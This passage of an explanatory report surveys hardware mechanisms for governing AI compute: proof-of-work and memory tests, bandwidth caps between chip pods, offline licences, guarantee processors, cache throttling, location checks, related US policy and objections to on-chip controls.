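Three of the four tasks occupy the chip's calculating circuits. In one, the chip tries random inputs to a formula until the output falls below a target, much as a cryptocurrency miner does. In another, it performs a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed it up. In the third, it multiplies two matrices, each with 32,768 rows and columns, using the same circuits as AI models.

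The matrix multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100. The verifier can check the chip's result, C, without multiplying A by B again. It can pick a random list of numbers, multiply the list by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. A few such checks will almost certainly catch a wrong answer. Five rounds take about a two-thousandth of the original computation.

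The fourth task tests memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB with random data, then at unpredictable times requests a result that the chip can compute only by reading the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the result takes over 350 milliseconds longer. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion weights, part of the random data no longer fitted, and the delay was easy to see.

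The memory test hardly slows the chip or raises its power draw, but it takes up three-quarters of the memory. In the remaining quarter, an honest user could still run the 7-billion-weight model from earlier sections with about 12,000 tokens of conversation, and a dishonest user could fine-tune the same model with QLoRA, which needs about 6 GB plus activations. The test therefore limits the size of the job on each chip but doesn't distinguish training from inference. The other three tasks take up less memory, but they run continuously, so they use more power and slow down legitimate work.

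Monfared and colleagues ran their tests alongside language models performing inference, not training. Larger models caused longer delays. The researchers did not set thresholds for raising an alarm or measure error rates, and they describe the results as indicators of activity, not proof of what a chip is doing. An operator could also have an identical spare chip answer the questions, unless the verifier tested all the chips at once.

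The tests might be most useful for chips that the operator says are idle. A chip fully occupied with the verifier's puzzles can't also run hidden training. But it would be cheaper for the operator to switch the chip off and let an inspector check that it stayed off.

### Capping the traffic between chips

A limit built into the hardware could prevent some violations without the verifier having to recognise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The ratings below come from that article, except for the throttle, which researchers described later.

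| Limit | What it depends on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow network around groups of chips | Data entering and leaving each group | Near-term |
| Networking limits inside the chips | Data exchanged, or number of linked chips | Speculative |
| Offline licence | Amount of computation | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processor | Any rule that it can check | Requires research and development |
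| Throttle on the chip's memory system | How a program uses memory, and who triggers the throttle | Simulated |

Scher and Thiergart propose blocking large training runs by capping the bandwidth between groups of chips. They would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 H100s. The chips in a pod would keep their fast links to one another but have only a very slow connection to anything outside the pod.

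Their example uses the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. In ordinary data parallelism, each pod would have to send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. A pod that only served text could read roughly 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which would require 13 megabytes per second. They suggest an illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but would make this kind of training about a hundred times slower. An earlier idea, from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, was to limit traffic outside the pod to 1 GB per second, but the low-communication run would need little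 more than 1% of that.

Pipeline parallelism wouldn't get around the lower cap. Even if a developer designed a model to pass unusually little data between its layers, only about 12.5 tokens per second could get from one pod to the next. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, still far below the 2.6 million tokens per second at which Llama 3.1 trained.

A developer could instead exchange updates much less often. At 1 megabit per second, a pod would take 18 hours to send the 8.1 GB of compressed updates in this example, long enough to complete about 10,500 training steps. DiLoCo's main tests used only 500 steps between exchanges, so the pods' versions of the model would probably drift too far apart to combine well. But a single pod could still train any model that fits inside it. If each chip performed 400 trillion FLOP per second, 128 H100s would pass 10^23 FLOP, the former US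 threshold for biological models, in 23 days.

#### Who else the cap would affect

Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch to a fast connection at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. But operators could also use this connection to send training updates. Speeding up only incoming data might be safer, since joint training requires the pod to send updates out and loading a model does not.

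The cap would make image and video services difficult or impossible, because a single video stream at 5 megabits per second is five times the limit. It would also stop a climate simulation that needed more than 128 chips, since those chips have to exchange data throughout the calculation. But a pod could still generate any amount of text, including synthetic training data for a model elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in under two years. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables, and each pod might need a metal cage to block hidden radio transmitters. The inspectors would not have to see any code, weights or data.

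Building the limit into the chips would reduce the need for inspections. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips that will exchange data at high speed only with one another. Chips break regularly in large clusters, and a fixed group makes them awkward to replace. In the other, each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and enforces a cap on how many can connect. A regulator can raise or lower the cap. To get around either system, an attacker might need to compromise only a few chips and use them as a bridge between groups.

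### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would limit how much computation a chip can do before its owner needs permission for more. A licence is a small file that allows a set amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles (the steps in which a chip operates). A meter in the chip counts down the allowance, and when it runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until the owner loads a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, so the scheme could work in data centres that are kept offline for security.

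O'Gara and colleagues explain how the chip would reject invalid licences. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can change. A serial number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, and a device number prevents them from using it on another chip. An attacker would then have to interfere with the meter, the memory or the circuit that slows the chip.

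To make such interference harder, one design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this budget as tight, because the blocks would also need defences against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. Intel has sold a much simpler version of the idea, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features in a processor when the customer pays.

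A meter that counts clock cycles cannot distinguish a climate simulation from a training run, so the licence issuer has to decide whether to trust the customer, using much the same evidence as an export official. Unlike the official, the issuer can decide again when the licence expires, and refuse to renew it if the customer has turned inspectors away.

This power could also harm honest customers. If the issuer's systems failed or its government had a dispute with the customer's, a job could stop before it finished. In one version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal speed, so the three-week job from the first section would take almost six years. Short licences give the regulator more control but increase the risk of such interruptions.

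*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms. The new chips would then take another 4 years to come into widespread use. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

### A second processor to check the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are designed to enforce more complicated rules than a licence that counts cycles can, such as rules about how a model was trained. James Petrie and colleagues propose placing a second, trusted processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This guarantee processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip.

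The processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data, check which other chips were taking part, and refuse to continue if the work broke a rule. It could also give a verifier signed statements about the work. These would provide some of the same evidence as re-execution without a separate trusted cluster. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys and might blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

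Unlike a bandwidth cap, FlexHEG could in principle enforce rules about content, but those rules would be as hard to write as the content tests for re-execution. All of an honest user's data would also have to pass through another processor, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. A faulty tamper sensor could destroy expensive hardware.

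The FlexHEG designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they say early ones may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

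### Slowing down chosen programs

Hardware could also slow some programs and leave others mostly unaffected. *Differential Architecture*, a paper for a 2026 computer-architecture conference, proposes mechanisms to limit the performance of targeted applications. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining these mechanisms with their classifier, so that the chip automatically restricts forbidden work.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, show how such a restriction might work. In a detailed simulation of an A100, they cut the chip's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size. This reduced the speed of reading a prompt by 80% but had almost no effect on generating text. When a chip reads a prompt, it uses the same weights for many tokens, so the cache saves many trips to the main memory.

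Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had the opposite effect. Text generation speed fell by 80%, because the chip had little other work to do while it waited. Prompt reading speed hardly changed, because the chip could do other calculations in the meantime.

The forward and backward passes of training also use each weight for many tokens, so a smaller cache should slow training but not text generation. However, Ma and colleagues tested only inference. A smaller cache would presumably also slow prompt reading and any scientific program that reuses data in a similar way.

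The throttle needs fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, and takes full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ma and colleagues suggest triggering it with a classifier on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority, but they leave detection to other researchers. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier triggered the throttle with the error rates in the earlier example, 303 harmless jobs out of 10,000 could run at a fifth of their normal speed.

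When the evidence is uncertain, a partial slowdown is easier to justify than a shutdown, and it would give investigators more time. If the HAWK project's 60 hours had consisted entirely of text generation, an 80% cut in speed would have extended them to 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

A manufacturer could also build a permanent restriction into a chip's design. *Chip architectures under advanced computing sanctions* (2025) examines how export rules could encourage gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. A chip's theoretical speed is a rough guide to how well it runs a given program. Performance was much easier to predict when constraints on the chip's design were added, with a spread up to 42 times narrower. These chips would suit buyers who only want to play games, but a hospital that uses AI to analyse scans would need different ones.

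### What current policy covers

The US rule of 19 November 2026 on renting out advanced chips mainly concerns who uses them. Sellers can tell from customer records whether they need a licence, so the chips need no new features.

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would also have to report evidence that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with.

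O'Gara and colleagues explain how a chip could prove its rough location over the internet. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

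Network delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. An owner who extracted the chip's private key could fake the chip's location by installing the key in another device near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

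In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that helps customers monitor their chips and can estimate the chips' locations from communication delays. It also collects readings such as power draw and utilisation, similar to those Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. Nvidia offers the software for finding faults and managing large fleets, not for checking what customers compute, and an operator with something to hide can decline to install it.

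Suppose a data centre in Singapore rents a thousand H200s to a company with a Chinese parent. A location check would confirm that the chips were in Singapore, and the November rule would require a licence because of the customer. Neither would show whether the customer was training a model, serving a chatbot or simulating the climate.

Treaty proposals go much further than current US policy. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include limits on communication between chips, four include kill switches, and three include offline licensing.

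### Objections and replies

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that the company's chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

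The danger of an on-chip control depends on how it works. If a chip obeys a remote shutdown command, someone who steals the key could disable a whole country's data centres. Under offline licensing, a thief with the issuer's key could create unlimited licences, which would defeat the controls but leave the chips running. A location check can work without any ability to shut down the chip. Some designers also recommend publishing security components openly so that outsiders can look for hidden functions.

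No protection is likely to stop a government that has the chips in its own laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this isn't necessary, because opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a powerful state, and inspectors might find the damage, much as nuclear inspectors look for broken seals. The article considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

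#### Why foreign buyers might refuse

Buyers today could object to American controls inside every chip, as India objected to American inspectors around a single Cray supercomputer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Even proposing such controls can make buyers suspicious and give them a reason to buy from Huawei or develop their own chips.

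One reply is to share control, for instance by requiring most of a group of governments to approve a shutdown. No one has designed such a system in detail. Another reply is to offer buyers something in return. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face export controls. That may persuade countries that want more American chips, but it is less likely to persuade a country that expects to make its own.

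#### Chips already in use

New on-chip features don't affect existing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands or more of these have no known owner. An operator planning a violation would prefer existing chips to new ones with a licence meter.

Some controls could work on older hardware. Software can check the location of an H100, and a slow network can surround chips of any age. O'Gara and colleagues therefore especially value mechanisms that need no new chip design. But a verifier can apply them only to chips it can find or whose owners cooperate. Older chips will also wear out and fall behind newer ones, although the computation needed for a given level of ability has been decreasing.

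#### Surveillance

A government that can read every chip's activity could use it to watch companies, researchers and political opponents. Rahman and Tajdari say that their nine readings measure physical effects such as heat and power, not the content of the work. A chip could reveal even less by running the classifier itself and sending only the result. More detailed measurements are riskier, since a record of which experts a model selects can reveal most of a user's text.

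Bandwidth caps and licences need less information than classifiers do. A cap works without anyone monitoring what the chips are doing, and a cycle counter reveals only how much the chips have been used. The power to withhold a licence could still be abused, for example to shut out competitors or academic critics, even if the government never saw any prompts.
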